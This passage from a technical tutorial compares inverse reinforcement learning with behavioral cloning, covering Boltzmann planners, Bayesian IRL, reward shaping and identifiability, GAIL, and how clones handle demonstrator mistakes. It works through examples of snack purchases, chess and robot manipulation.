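There are several ways to interpret that extra 0.50. Rawat and Rust explain that economists reached the same equations separately, by assuming that people always choose the best option but have passing reasons that an observer can't see. Under that assumption, the salad was the right choice on all 20 evenings when the worker bought one. In maximum-entropy IRL, the extra term acts as a preference for randomness itself. The two interpretations predict the same purchases, but they have different implications for whether a system that bought a doughnut every evening would serve the worker well.

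The term "Boltzmann rationality" also covers planners that make different predictions. Ziebart and colleagues give an example with three equally good routes from A to B. One road out of A leads straight to B, and the other later forks into two routes. Their model gives each route a probability of 1/3. A planner that compares only the best route after each turn gives 1/2 to the direct route and 1/4 to each of the others, and the probabilities change for the trip back. If drivers used all three routes equally, a search using the second planner would have to assign the direct route a lower reward to explain their choices.

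The 2008 method needed an approximation when actions had uncertain outcomes. Rawat and Rust note that it counted randomness in the environment as well as in the person's choices, which biased the model toward taking risks. Ziebart and colleagues corrected this in 2010 by counting only the randomness in the choices, a quantity they called causal entropy.

*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) proved that, with unlimited data, this kind of IRL is equivalent to minimizing log loss over the policies that some allowed reward would produce. With finite data, the equivalence still holds if actions have deterministic outcomes. In both cases, this kind of IRL amounts to behavioral cloning with a policy class built from a planner, an environment and a set of rewards.

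### Keeping more than one reward

The methods so far return one reward, or one policy, even when the recordings support many. Ramachandran and Amir instead computed a probability for every reward in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007). They start from a prior P(R), the probability of each reward before seeing any data, and update it with Bayes' theorem:

P(R | data) ∝ P(R) × Πᵢ π_R(aᵢ | sᵢ).

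Here π_R is the policy that a Boltzmann planner would follow under reward R, and the product runs over all recorded choices. The prior can express a belief that most states have almost no reward, or that a few goal states have a high reward. Ramachandran and Amir proved that Ng and Russell's method gives the most probable reward under one such prior when the demonstrator's policy is optimal and fully known.

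For the evening snacks, suppose that every difference in reward is equally likely beforehand. The probability that the doughnut is worth the detour is then about 95% if β = 1 and about 1% if β = 2. The posterior accounts for the small sample of 100 evenings, but it treats β as known. An engineer who is unsure about β would need a prior for it too, and the answer would depend largely on that prior, because the purchases provide information only about the product of β and the difference in reward.

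Nobody can calculate the posterior directly when there are many states. Ramachandran and Amir's algorithm, PolicyWalk, takes a random walk through possible rewards. It proposes a small change to the current reward, checks whether the best policy has changed, and accepts or rejects the change so that the walk spends more time on more probable rewards. The system can then act by optimizing the average of the rewards visited. Ramachandran and Amir proved that this minimizes the expected loss from not knowing the true reward.

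### The ambiguity that rationality leaves

Even if the demonstrator is perfectly rational and we have watched them in every state, several changes to the reward would make no difference to their behavior. We can add the same constant to every reward, as long as the task always lasts the same amount of time. (If the person can end it early, adding 10 to the reward for each step gives them a reason to prolong it.) We can also multiply every reward by the same positive number. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, conclude that comparing an inferred reward directly with the true one isn't a useful test, and that it is better to compare the behavior the two produce.

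Doubling every reward does make a Boltzmann planner's choices more consistent, but halving β at the same time cancels the effect. This is why the purchases couldn't settle the question of the detour.

The most troublesome change is potential-based shaping. Choose any function h that assigns a number to each state, and let

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a) + γh(s′) − h(s).

Over a whole run, each γh(s′) cancels the next step's −h(s), leaving only −h(s₀) for the starting state. Every policy's total changes by the same amount, so the best policy doesn't change.

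For example, suppose a worker is at a junction where a left turn leads to a bakery and a right turn leads home. The trip ends at either place, and γ is 0.9. The worker's true reward is 1 for being at the bakery and 0 for everything else. Setting h to 1 at the bakery and 0 elsewhere gives a new reward of 0.9 for turning left and 0 for being at the bakery. Both rewards make the left turn worth 0.9 and the right turn worth 0, so nobody can tell from a record of the worker's turns which reward is the true one.

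Then the bakery moves to the street on the right. A system with the true reward turns right, but one with the shaped reward still turns left, because it gets 0.9 for the turn that used to lead to the bakery. This happens whenever the learned reward for states and actions incorporates the old transition probabilities.

Rawat and Rust describe an extreme case in which the inferred reward for each action is the logarithm of the demonstrator's probability of taking it. A soft planner with β = 1 then fits the recordings perfectly. The probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the soft value of every state is log 1 = 0. This holds for any transitions, so optimizing this reward in a new environment reproduces the old policy, as behavioral cloning would.

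### Rewards that transfer

One remedy is to fix some rewards in advance. If the engineer knows the reward of one action in every state, along with the transition probabilities, the discount factor and β, the demonstrator's policy determines all the other rewards. Rawat and Rust describe a study of people reading serialized fiction in which the researchers set the reward for quitting to zero. If the assumed value is wrong, the model can fit the recordings perfectly and still predict the wrong behavior in new conditions.

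Watching the same person in different environments also helps. A single trip after the bakery moved would rule out the reward for turning left. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch proved in *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) that if a demonstrator follows the soft planner, observing them in two sufficiently different environments, or with two different discount factors, can determine the reward up to a constant.

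In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) studied how to choose environments when demonstrations are hard to obtain. Their algorithm selects the environment where the next demonstration is expected to reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. They tested it on small artificial environments with 20 states and 5 actions. Each method learned from 100 demonstrations, and the researchers measured its largest loss across 1,000 new environments.

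| Method | Training environments equally different from one another | Some training environments much more alike than others |
|---|---|---|
| IRL, one environment | 18.2 | 24.4 |
| Behavioral cloning, one environment | 15.1 | 20.0 |
| IRL, ten environments in rotation | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| IRL, environments chosen by the algorithm | 2.9 | 12.6 |

Losses are multiplied by 100, and lower is better. In both columns, IRL from a single environment did worse than a clone, even though its planner matched the simulated demonstrator exactly. So the usual argument that a reward transfers better than a policy fails here when the demonstrations come from one environment. With several equally different environments, IRL cut the loss by more than 80%. With the less even set, rotating through the environments helped little, and the choice of environment mattered much more.

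In a second test, the researchers used 100 small mazes with goals of different worth. When the algorithm chose the mazes, 20 demonstrations produced the same performance as 100 did with rotation. The algorithm often picked unsolvable mazes. When walls blocked every goal but left open space, the simulated demonstrator wandered at random, which showed that all the squares it could reach were equally good.

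Villin and colleagues assume that the demonstrator follows the soft planner with a known β, though they show that an error in this assumption adds a loss proportional to how suboptimal the demonstrator is. All their test environments were small enough to solve exactly. A demonstrator's systematic errors may also differ between environments, in which case changing the environment no longer isolates the reward.

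### Adversarial imitation

Some methods use most of this machinery and deliver a policy instead of a reward. The best known is generative adversarial imitation learning, or GAIL, which Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon introduced in 2016. It trains two models against each other. A discriminator D looks at a state and an action and estimates the probability that they came from the demonstrator and not from the learner. The learner acts in the environment and uses reinforcement learning to find a policy that the discriminator can't tell from the demonstrator's. In Rawat and Rust's notation, the objective is

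min over π, max over D: E_demonstrator[log D(s, a)] + E_π[log(1 − D(s, a))] − λH(π),

where H is the causal entropy of the policy and λ sets how much it counts.

If the demonstrator produces a state-action pair three times as often as the learner, the best discriminator outputs 0.75 for it. The learner then has an incentive to produce that pair more often. Unlike cloning, this method includes the states the learner itself reaches in the comparison, so the discriminator also penalizes steering that leads to the edge of the road.

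Once the learner matches the demonstrator perfectly, the discriminator outputs 0.5 everywhere. Every action then gets the same reward, so there is no useful reward to transfer to another environment. Before that point, its output depends on how often each policy visits each state, and therefore on the training environment. In the tests by Villin and colleagues, GAIL had the largest losses of any method in new environments, 26.6 with the equally different set and 96.1 with the other.

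Adversarial IRL, a later variant, tries to recover a reward by splitting the discriminator's score into a reward and a shaping term. Rawat and Rust describe a test on a simulated four-legged robot. After researchers disabled two of its legs, the policy from GAIL failed completely, while a robot trained on the reward from adversarial IRL learned a new way to crawl. The proof that this method finds the true reward holds only if each action always has the same outcome in a given state and the reward depends only on the state. The worker's preference for a shorter walk would break the second condition if the penalty for walking depended on the action.

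### What the search costs

Behavioral cloning needs only the recordings, but IRL also has to solve a planning problem for each candidate reward to work out how the planner would behave under it. With 1,000 states and 5 actions, one round of updates to the values takes about 5 million operations, and the values may take many rounds to settle. The search then changes the reward and solves the planning problem again. According to *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the standard Bayesian method may have to do this thousands of times.

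The number of states also grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe them. A robot arm with seven joints and 100 possible angles for each has 100 trillion states, before counting speeds or objects. Guided Cost Learning, a 2016 method that Rawat and Rust describe, made such tasks manageable by using neural networks for the reward and estimating the model's average features from sampled runs. It also improves the policy slightly after each change to the reward instead of fully solving the planning problem.

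Even with a good reward, the planner also has to know where actions lead. Engineers can supply the transition probabilities, build a simulator, or let the learner practice in the real environment, though a car learning this way will drive badly at first. Some newer methods use only the recorded transitions, but a careful driver's recordings contain few examples of what happens after a bad turn. Rawat and Rust report that methods which match the demonstrator's visits, including GAIL, can't determine the values of actions missing from the recordings unless the engineer adds assumptions.

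Until recently, the best general guarantees for IRL were weaker than those for cloning, despite this extra access. Their error bounds shrank in proportion to 1/√n for n demonstrations. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour improved this to 1/n for rewards that are weighted sums of features, matching the rate Foster and colleagues had proved for log-loss cloning. The IRL result defines error by comparing the learned behavior with the demonstrator's in the same environment, so it does not cover changes to the environment, such as the bakery moving.

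## How to count what each method assumes about the human

Cloning and IRL both start from assumptions about the demonstrator. Listing them is a simple way to see which method involves more human modeling.

| Subject of the assumption | Behavioral cloning | IRL |
|---|---|---|
| What the person was reacting to | The inputs include it | The states include it |
| How the person might behave | The policy class contains the person's policy | Some allowed reward leads the planner to the person's policy |
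| How the person turns goals into actions | None | A planner, such as Boltzmann rationality with a known β |
| What the person expects actions to lead to | None | Usually the true transition probabilities |
| How much the person cares about the future | None | A discount factor |
| What the person might care about | None | The reward features |

On this list, IRL assumes more, and its four extra assumptions all concern the person's psychology. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) describes the usual assumption that people act optimally, apart from some noise, given how the world really works. The expert described earlier, who avoided a fast road because she wrongly believed it was closed, violates this assumption. The discount factor matters just as much. An employee who saves nothing for retirement may not care about comfort in old age, or may care little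 about anything that far off. An engineer who fixes the discount factor in advance has largely decided between these explanations.

### What cloning takes for granted

Cloning's two assumptions can be hard to satisfy. In *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, Park and Levine (2026) studied them with a simulated robot arm. They wrote scripts that moved the arm roughly as people do, smoothly and in many different styles, with occasional mistakes and recoveries. The scripts could produce up to 200,000 steps of data per second, so the researchers could rule out a shortage of data as the cause of a failure.

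Imitating the humanlike scripts required a very large policy class. For older, simpler scripts, engineers typically use networks with about half a million parameters, and larger ones help little. With the humanlike scripts, performance on two basic tasks kept improving up to about 500 million parameters, even though the network received the exact positions of objects and didn't have to interpret images.

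The scale of the inputs also had an unexpected effect. Park and Levine gave four networks the same information but scaled the numbers differently, for example by multiplying the coordinates by 10. The networks fit the data almost equally well, but their success at the tasks differed substantially. The researchers think the scaling changed how the networks behaved in situations missing from the data.

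Cloning often also assumes that the person reacts only to the current situation, because a policy π(a | s) chooses actions from that situation alone. But people also follow plans they made earlier. Park and Levine tested cloning on demonstrations produced by scripts. In two of their tasks, clones that chose one action at a time from the current situation failed almost completely, even with unlimited data, while clones that chose half a second of movement at once did much better. The gap narrowed when the script made a new plan at every step, so part of the failure came from assuming that a demonstrator who plans only reacts. The scripted demonstrations also reproduced several problems that engineers had reported with human recordings.

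### Counting the unknowns

Rawat and Rust give a formula for how much IRL has to infer. Let |S| be the number of states and |A| the number of actions in each. The probabilities in each state add up to 1, so a policy contains |S|(|A| − 1) independent numbers. The person's preferences and beliefs take

1 + |S|(|A| − 1) + |S|²|A|

numbers. These are a discount factor, the rewards, and the probability the person assigns to each possible next state after each action.

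With 10 states and 2 actions, the policy supplies 10 numbers, while preferences and beliefs take 1 + 10 + 200 = 211. Someone who knew the policy perfectly would therefore have 10 equations for 211 unknowns. (Twenty of the probabilities follow from the others because they must add up to 1, but that still leaves 191 unknowns.) With 100 states and 5 actions, there are 400 equations for 50,401 unknowns.

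The engineer has to fill the gap with assumptions. In the smaller example, assuming that the person's beliefs match the true transition probabilities fixes 200 numbers, and choosing a discount factor fixes one more. That leaves 10 unknown rewards and 10 known probabilities, just enough to solve for the rewards. Of the 211 numbers that describe the person, 201, or about 95%, come from assumptions rather than from what the person did.

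The formula leaves out some assumptions. It treats the reward of one action in each state as known, which adds another 10 to the count. As in the bakery example, a mistake in these rewards can go unnoticed until the environment changes. The formula also assumes the planner is known, and Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows how many more reward functions fit the same behavior when it isn't.

Engineers can reduce the number of unknowns by modeling the reward as a weighted sum of features. With three features, they have only three weights to infer from the 10 probabilities, so a poor fit would show that something in the model is wrong. But they have to assume that the person cares only about those features.

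Researchers can also assume a person's goal and infer their beliefs. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players in which the researchers assumed a reward of 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it. This let them infer how servers thought the direction of a serve affected their chances, and they attributed the players' suboptimal choices to distorted beliefs.

Rawat and Rust point out that even the newer IRL methods that learn only from recorded transitions assume the person has accurate beliefs about what their actions will lead to. The assumption is harder to see in these methods because the engineer doesn't have to write down any probabilities.

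### Reduced-form and structural models

Economists face a similar choice when they study behavior. A reduced-form model summarizes what people do under given conditions, as a clone does. A structural model explains their behavior in terms of preferences and beliefs, as IRL does. Rawat and Rust use a study of Danish car taxes to show what the extra assumptions make possible.

Denmark has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. The tax has varied little, so past purchases provide little direct evidence of what people would buy if it were lower. Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues inferred people's preferences from their behavior under the high tax, then simulated the car market under other taxes. They found that lowering the tax on new cars while raising the tax on gas could make most Danes better off, increase revenue and reduce carbon dioxide emissions.

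If the tax had changed often enough, a reduced-form model could have predicted some of these effects on purchases. It could not have estimated whether people would be better off, because it contains nothing about what they want. The snack buyer's clone can do neither. If the price of a doughnut doubled, the clone would keep buying them at the same rate, because the record contains no prices. An IRL system could respond to the new price, but only if someone added an assumption about how much the worker cares about money.

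Economists have sometimes tested such predictions with field experiments. Rawat and Rust report cases in which researchers fitted a structural model to the control group, and the model accurately predicted how the treatment group would change its behavior. But they warn that a structural model built on wrong assumptions can fail in new conditions just as a reduced-form model does.

### Writing a clone as IRL

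The table makes the two methods look more different than they are. In the previous section, using the log of the demonstrator's policy as the reward made a soft planner with β = 1 behave exactly like the demonstrator. Using the log of a clone's policy makes the planner behave exactly like the clone, provided the clone gives every action some probability.

For the worker's evenings, this gives a reward of log 0.80 = −0.22 for a doughnut and log 0.20 = −1.61 for a salad. The difference is 1.39, the same as IRL inferred from these purchases earlier. For the mornings, the rewards are −2.30 and −0.11, and the difference is 2.20, which also matches what IRL found.

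If the reward can be anything, assuming a soft planner rules out almost no behavior. A model that assigns a high reward to smoking would perfectly fit the smoker who wishes to quit. A good fit therefore isn't evidence that people plan the way the model assumes.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) turns this observation into a two-step method. An engineer first fits a clone, then solves a linear equation that converts the logarithms of the clone's probabilities into a reward. The equation uses the transition probabilities, the discount factor and a rule that fixes the average reward in each state. Everything that IRL assumes beyond cloning enters in the second step.

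The paper also proves that the second step is sometimes unnecessary. If the demonstrator is a soft planner, and the environment and discount factor stay the same, the log-policy reward gives the same difference in value between any two policies as the true reward. An engineer who only wants to know which of two policies would serve the person better can therefore stop after fitting the clone. The second step matters when the environment or discount factor changes, or when someone wants to interpret the reward.

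### When the two training objectives coincide

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved the equivalence between IRL and log loss for tasks with a fixed number of steps and no discounting. They did so by comparing two ways of scoring a candidate reward r against a recording. The first is the log loss of the policy that a soft planner would follow under r. The second is an IRL loss, which measures how far the total reward in the recording falls short of J*(r), the best score the soft planner could expect, including its bonus for randomness.

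The proof starts with the formula for the soft planner's choices, which we can rearrange as

(1/β) log π(aₜ | sₜ) = Q(sₜ, aₜ) − V(sₜ).

Q(sₜ, aₜ) is the immediate reward plus the average value of the next state. Substitute this into the formula and add up all the steps in a recording. Apart from chance, the value of each new state cancels the average value expected one step earlier, leaving

−(1/β) Σ log π(aₜ | sₜ) = [J*(r) − Σ r(sₜ, aₜ)] + Σ δₜ.

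The left side is the log loss divided by β, and the expression in brackets is the IRL loss. Each δₜ measures luck as the difference between the value of the state that came up and the average value expected beforehand.

This explains why the equivalence needs either unlimited data, where luck averages out to zero, or a task without luck. The losses also match if the allowed rewards are the logarithms of the clone's possible policies, divided by β. Every state then has a value of zero, so luck makes no difference. Training a clone is therefore the same problem as IRL with these rewards, in any environment and with any amount of data.

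In other cases the losses can differ. Suppose a driver happens to get green lights all the way across a city. The IRL loss includes the reward from this luck, while the log loss depends only on the driver's choices in the situations that came up. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also show that the luck term can make the log loss harder to minimize, because the search may get stuck at a solution that isn't the best one. The IRL loss doesn't have this problem.

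Because of this equivalence, we can't tell how much a system assumes about the human just from whether its designers call it cloning or IRL. In the environment where the demonstrations took place, IRL with an unrestricted reward is as flexible as an unrestricted clone. IRL assumes more when an engineer restricts the reward or uses the learned reward in a new environment.

### Modeling the person or the correct answers

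Cloning can even assume more about the human than a reward-based method does. Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025) argue this in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* for supervised fine-tuning on questions paired with good answers. A math problem may have millions of acceptable solutions that differ in method, wording or punctuation. The model only has to produce one, but log loss trains it to match how often a particular person would write each one.

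They compare two assumptions:

- **Demonstrator class:** The person's policy belongs to a known set of policies. The rule that makes an answer correct can be anything.
- **Reward class:** The rule that scores answers belongs to a known set of rewards. The person can choose among answers in any way.

A smaller set is a stronger assumption, but it lets the model learn from fewer examples. To compare the sizes of the sets, Joshi and colleagues add the condition that the demonstrator is optimal. When answers are either right or wrong, an optimal demonstrator never gives a wrong one.

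A single rule for correctness is compatible with many policies. Suppose there are ten questions with three correct answers each. For each question, the person might use any one, any two or all three of the correct answers, giving seven possibilities. Even if the person always chooses evenly among the answers they use, there are 7¹⁰ possible policies, or about 282 million.

Going from policies to rewards doesn't create this problem. For each policy, we can define an artificial reward that counts an answer as correct if the policy ever gives it, so there are never more of these rewards than policies. Joshi and colleagues prove that a learner that does well on the artificial reward for an optimal demonstrator also does well on the true one. Any guarantee for small sets of rewards therefore also covers small sets of policies, but a guarantee for small sets of policies doesn't always cover small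 sets of rewards.

They show this with an example in which minimizing log loss fails. Every question has two possible answers, yes and no. Under the true rule, only "no" is correct, so the demonstrator always answers no. Under the other rule, both answers are correct. The policy class contains every policy that gives only correct answers under at least one of the rules.

Minimizing log loss makes the learner answer no to every question in its training data. On a new question, it could answer yes without increasing its loss, because the second rule allows that. If nearly all later questions are new, the learner could be wrong nearly every time, however many examples it has seen. A real neural network trained only on "no" would almost certainly keep answering no, but because of how networks generalize, not because of log loss alone.

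A smaller policy class can also fail. Suppose we allow only policies that choose evenly among the answers a rule accepts. One rule accepts 10 answers and another accepts 11, with only one answer in common. The person always gives that shared answer. Its probability is 1/10 under the first rule and 1/11 under the second, so minimizing log loss selects the first. If the second rule is true, the learner is right only 10% of the time, though it could be right every time by repeating the answer it saw.

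Joshi and colleagues propose a method that avoids both failures. The learner starts by giving every candidate rule the same weight and picks the answer whose supporting rules have the most total weight. After seeing the person's answer, it discards every rule that would mark that answer wrong, then doubles the weight of each remaining rule that would mark its own answer wrong. The total weight never increases, but the true rule's weight doubles with every mistake. With N rules, the learner can therefore make at most log₂ N mistakes, or 19 for a million rules.

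This argument covers a narrower problem than IRL usually does. It treats each answer as a single action, so the learner doesn't need to model the person's beliefs about consequences or concern for the future. It also assumes that the person is always right, which is a strong assumption about the human. In the snack buyer example, the worker chose both doughnuts and salads in the morning and in the evening, so both would have to be correct at both times. A system that always bought salads or always bought doughnuts would then count as perfect. Joshi and colleagues also cover demonstrators who make mistakes, but they then guarantee only that the learner does nearly as well as the demonstrator, and it may need many more examples.

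### Testing human models on the road

Even if IRL assumes more, its assumptions may be worth making because they can replace data. *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (Swamy, Schulz and colleagues, 2019) tested this in human–robot interaction, using a simulated robot car that had to deal with a simulated human driver. Simulating the driver let the researchers control how well it matched the robot's assumptions.

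The robot started in the middle lane of a three-lane road, with trucks blocking the middle and right lanes ahead and the human's car behind it. The best plan was to merge into the left lane in front of the human, who would slow down to make room. The researchers compared three approaches:

- **Rational planner:** The robot assumed that the driver was maximizing a weighted sum of five features, such as making progress and avoiding other cars. It used IRL to infer the weights.
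- **Neural network:** The robot learned to predict the driver's movements from examples, without assuming that the driver had goals. This is a clone used for prediction.
- **No human model:** The robot learned its own policy by trial and error.

When the assumptions about the driver were exactly right, the robot with the rational planner merged in front from the start. It had seen data only from a human driving alone, but its model already included a preference for avoiding collisions. The robot with the neural network waited for the human to pass. More recordings didn't help. Letting the robot collect its own data didn't help either, because it never tried to merge in front and so never saw the driver make room. It caught up only when the researchers added examples of the best possible plan, and it needed about ten times as much data. Trial and error required several orders of magnitude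 more data and still did worse.

The researchers then changed the driver in eight ways that violated the rational planner's assumptions. For example, they gave the driver blind spots, made it plan one step ahead instead of five, or made it try to stay in front of the robot. The neural network caught up with the rational planner in most of these cases but never did better than it.

This was partly because two errors canceled out. The robot with the rational planner wrongly predicted that the aggressive driver would slow down, so it merged. With an accurate prediction it would have waited, because it could plan only a few steps ahead, but merging turned out to be better over the whole drive. Swamy and colleagues expect that neural networks would usually perform better eventually if they had enough of the right data. Their experiment is good evidence that a rational planner can reduce the data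 needed, but much weaker evidence that it is safe to use when its assumptions are wrong.

Later researchers tried models of humans between these extremes. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) presented a model that assigns a probability to each possible human policy and updates these probabilities as it observes a person's actions during a single episode. Because a policy covers many choices, the model could learn that someone kept making the same kind of mistake. It predicted people's behavior as well as models trained by imitation did, with far less data.

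*Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested a system called ROTE on real people. ROTE uses a language model to write short programs that might explain what a person is doing, then gives more weight to the programs that best fit the person's actions. Ten people acted out ten routines in a grid world, such as patrolling clockwise. ROTE predicted their next moves more accurately than a behavioral cloning model or a system that inferred goals and beliefs, and about as well as 25 people who tried to predict the same moves.

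ROTE also did best when scripted agents were moved to a new environment. But people acting out simple routines are an easy case for a system that describes behavior as programs. Human predictors were still much better when the task had a goal, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner.

### Stated assumptions and absorbed information

ROTE assumes that the person follows a fixed routine, not that they maximize a reward. Its designers chose this assumption and wrote it into the language model's instructions. The model also relies on what it learned about human routines from its training data, which nobody wrote down as an assumption.

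A designer states an assumption about the human by choosing a planner, a discount factor or a list of features. A system absorbs information about people when training adjusts its parameters to fit their behavior. IRL usually has more stated assumptions, while cloning usually absorbs more information. In the driving simulation, the rational planner had five weights to infer, while the neural network had more than 30,000. Much of what a network learns may concern the task and not the person, so we can't infer from the number of parameters how detailed its human model is, or whether it has one.

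The snack buyer's clone contains only two probabilities, so it is easy to inspect. It reproduces the worker's pattern of ordering one thing in the morning and buying another at night, though no engineer assumed that pattern. In a network trained on thousands of workers, the conflict between morning and evening might be spread over millions of parameters, and an engineer would have to suspect it was there before testing for it. The rewards that IRL infers from the snack buyer's purchases depend on a stated choice of β, and anyone who disagrees with that choice can change it and recalculate.

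## How a clone degrades when the demonstrator makes mistakes

Suppose the worker wants to eat salad in the evening, and the 80 doughnuts are lapses. A clone that samples from its learned probabilities will make about 80 mistakes in 100 evenings, and a clone that always takes the most likely action will make 100. If the worker prefers doughnuts and bought the 20 salads by mistake, the first clone will make about 20 mistakes and the second will make none.

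In the mornings the result is reversed, because the worker ordered only 10 doughnuts and 90 salads. The table shows the expected number of mistakes in each case.

| Mistaken snack | Sampling, 100 evenings | Likeliest action, 100 evenings | Sampling, 100 mornings | Likeliest action, 100 mornings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doughnut | 80 | 100 | 10 | 0 |
| Salad | 20 | 0 | 90 | 100 |

### The error-rate rule

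If a fraction e of the demonstrator's actions in some situation are mistakes, a clone that samples from the demonstrator's action distribution also errs with probability e. With two possible actions, a clone that always takes the most likely one never errs if e is below 1/2 and always errs if e is above 1/2.

Temperatures between these extremes give intermediate results. A temperature of τ raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales them to sum to 1. At a temperature of 0.5, the evening odds of 4 to 1 become 16 to 1, so the clone buys about 94 doughnuts in 100 evenings.

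The rule applies to each situation separately, so totals can be misleading. If doughnuts are always the mistake, the worker makes 90 mistakes in 200 choices. A clone that always takes the most likely action avoids the 10 morning mistakes but makes 20 more in the evening, for a total of 100.

When there are more than two possible actions, a clone that always takes its most likely action can choose correctly even if the demonstrator does so less than half the time. Suppose a chess player finds the best move in some position 40% of the time and otherwise plays one of six bad moves, each 10% of the time. A clone that samples moves in the same proportions errs 60% of the time, while one that always plays its most likely move never errs. But if the player's mistakes were all the same bad move, the second clone would play that move every time.

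### Chess players who blunder in different ways

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Transcendence* that a clone can sometimes outperform its expert, although Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis write that an imitator is not generally intended to. Zhang's team trained small language models on chess games from the website Lichess, using only games between players below a certain rating. The training data included the moves and result of each game, but not the board, the rules or the players' ratings.

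Chess models trained on games by players rated below 1000 and below 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500 at a temperature of 0.001, which is almost the same as always choosing the most likely move. They outplayed everyone in their training data only at low temperatures. Each model's rating came from 300 games against three levels of the chess program Stockfish, and a model lost a game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

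Zhang and colleagues also proved that plain sampling can't produce this result under their assumptions. If every player contributes equally in every position, a sampling clone's expected reward is the average of the players' expected rewards, which can't exceed the best player's. Lowering the temperature works more like a vote, making the clone more likely to play the move most players prefer and less likely to play a blunder only a few would make.

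The vote changed the quality of play less than the ratings might suggest. In games played by the model trained on players rated below 1000, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 increased the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%. The estimated chance of winning rose by an average of only 2.15 percentage points per position, and most of that gain came from a small number of positions. The error-rate rule counts all mistakes equally, but in chess avoiding one blunder can matter more than making many slightly better moves.

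The model trained on players rated below 1500 did not surpass them at any temperature. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a lack of diversity: in positions that came up more than 100 times, players' moves varied least in this dataset. In their view, a player rated 1000 resembles a player rated 1500 who makes random errors, but a player rated 1500 does not resemble a player rated 2000 who does the same. The mistakes that remain at 1500 are ones that many players of that strength make.

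This explanation fits the rule, but three datasets are not much evidence for it. Zhang and colleagues did not vary the diversity of the games while keeping the players' skill the same. A small model that plays without seeing the board might also struggle to get far beyond 1500, whatever games it learns from.

### Scattered errors and shared misconceptions

A follow-up experiment controlled the errors directly. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) simulated experts who wrote about a fictional world of people, places and facts. Each expert knew some of the facts and had random false beliefs about the rest. The researchers trained the language model GPT-2 on the experts' writing and asked it to complete statements of fact.

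A model trained on 100 experts, each right about only 20% of the facts, answered more than 80% of the questions correctly when it gave its most likely answer. This worked because about 20 of the experts agreed on each true answer, while the other 80 were divided among many false ones. When the model sampled its answers at a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to the experts' own.

Real people often share misconceptions, and a vote then favors them. Abreu and colleagues show that a clone can still do better than its demonstrators if people write mostly about what they know. For example, suppose a lawyer and a doctor each answer 90% of questions correctly in their own field and 50% in the other's, so each scores 70% on an equal mix. If the lawyer writes 90% of the training answers about law and the doctor writes 90% of those about medicine, a sampling clone is right 0.9 × 90% + 0.1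 × 50% = 86% of the time.

This is consistent with the proof about sampling, which assumes that everyone contributes equally in every situation. But it means that a clone's errors depend on how much each person contributes. If the people who contributed the most were also the most mistaken, a clone could do worse than the average person in its data.

### Skill and consistency in robot demonstrations

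Errors are harder to count in robotics than in chess because a fumbled grasp consists of many small movements and errors compound over a task. Researchers therefore usually train clones on different people's demonstrations and compare how often the clones succeed.

Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, had six people operate simulated robot arms by remote control. Two were experienced, two were adequate and two were inexperienced, and each pair provided 100 demonstrations of each task. In one task, the arm moved a can from one bin to another, and in a harder one, it placed a square nut on a rod. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the clones succeeded.

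| Task and type of clone | Inexperienced | Adequate | Experienced | Inexperienced and experienced together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can, current observation only | 56.7 | 72.0 | 83.3 | 76.0 |
| Can, with past observations | 92.0 | 95.3 | 99.3 | 100.0 |
| Nut, current observation only | 22.0 | 27.3 | 58.7 | 46.7 |
| Nut, with past observations | 39.3 | 45.3 | 66.0 | 73.3 |

Clones of the experienced operators did better in every row. But giving the clone past observations nearly closed the gap on the can task, so part of the apparent damage from unskilled demonstrators came from the lack of those observations. An operator may pause before a grasp and then move while the scene looks exactly the same, so a clone needs memory to predict when the pause should end.

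Adding the inexperienced operators' 100 demonstrations to the experienced operators' 100 improved the clones that had a memory but worsened those that didn't. So whether imperfect data hurts depends on the type of clone as well as the demonstrator.

Mandlekar and colleagues also collected a dataset in which the operator failed on purpose in half of the demonstrations. From each of 100 starting positions, the operator placed the can correctly once and threw it out of the bin once. A clone that reproduced this mixture would succeed half the time. The researchers reported success rates of 64.0% for a clone without past observations and 70.0% for one with them, but they took the best of 40 evaluations during training, each with 50 runs. If a clone's true success rate were 50% throughout, its best evaluation would reach about 65% by luck. The 64.0% is therefore about what we would expect from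 a clone that reproduced the mixture, and the 70.0% is only slightly higher.

A clone can also fail when every demonstration succeeds. In *Training Humans to Teach Robots*, Sun, Zhu and Howard (2026) wrote scripts that always completed a simulated task, then varied how they completed it. With 30 consistent demonstrations, clones succeeded in 87.5% of grasping runs and 62.5% of peg-insertion runs. When the path, grasp angle or timing varied between demonstrations, success fell by an average of 70 percentage points.

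The clone made errors even though the demonstrations contained none, apparently because 30 demonstrations were too few for it to learn such varied behavior. The error-rate rule would give an error rate of zero here, but it applies only if the clone has learned the demonstrator's probabilities.

Sun and colleagues then tested whether people could learn to be more consistent. Ten novices practiced with a headset that displayed a recommended path, grasp and speed, while ten others practiced without it. Both groups then recorded new demonstrations without guidance. On the practiced task, the success rate of robots trained by the guided group rose from 14% to 75%, while the other group's fell from 17% to 15%. Two months later, robots trained by the guided group picked up unfamiliar fruit 84.6% of the time, compared with 45.6% for the other group. These results come from one type of robot and one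 learning method, but they show that much of the damage came from habits people could change.

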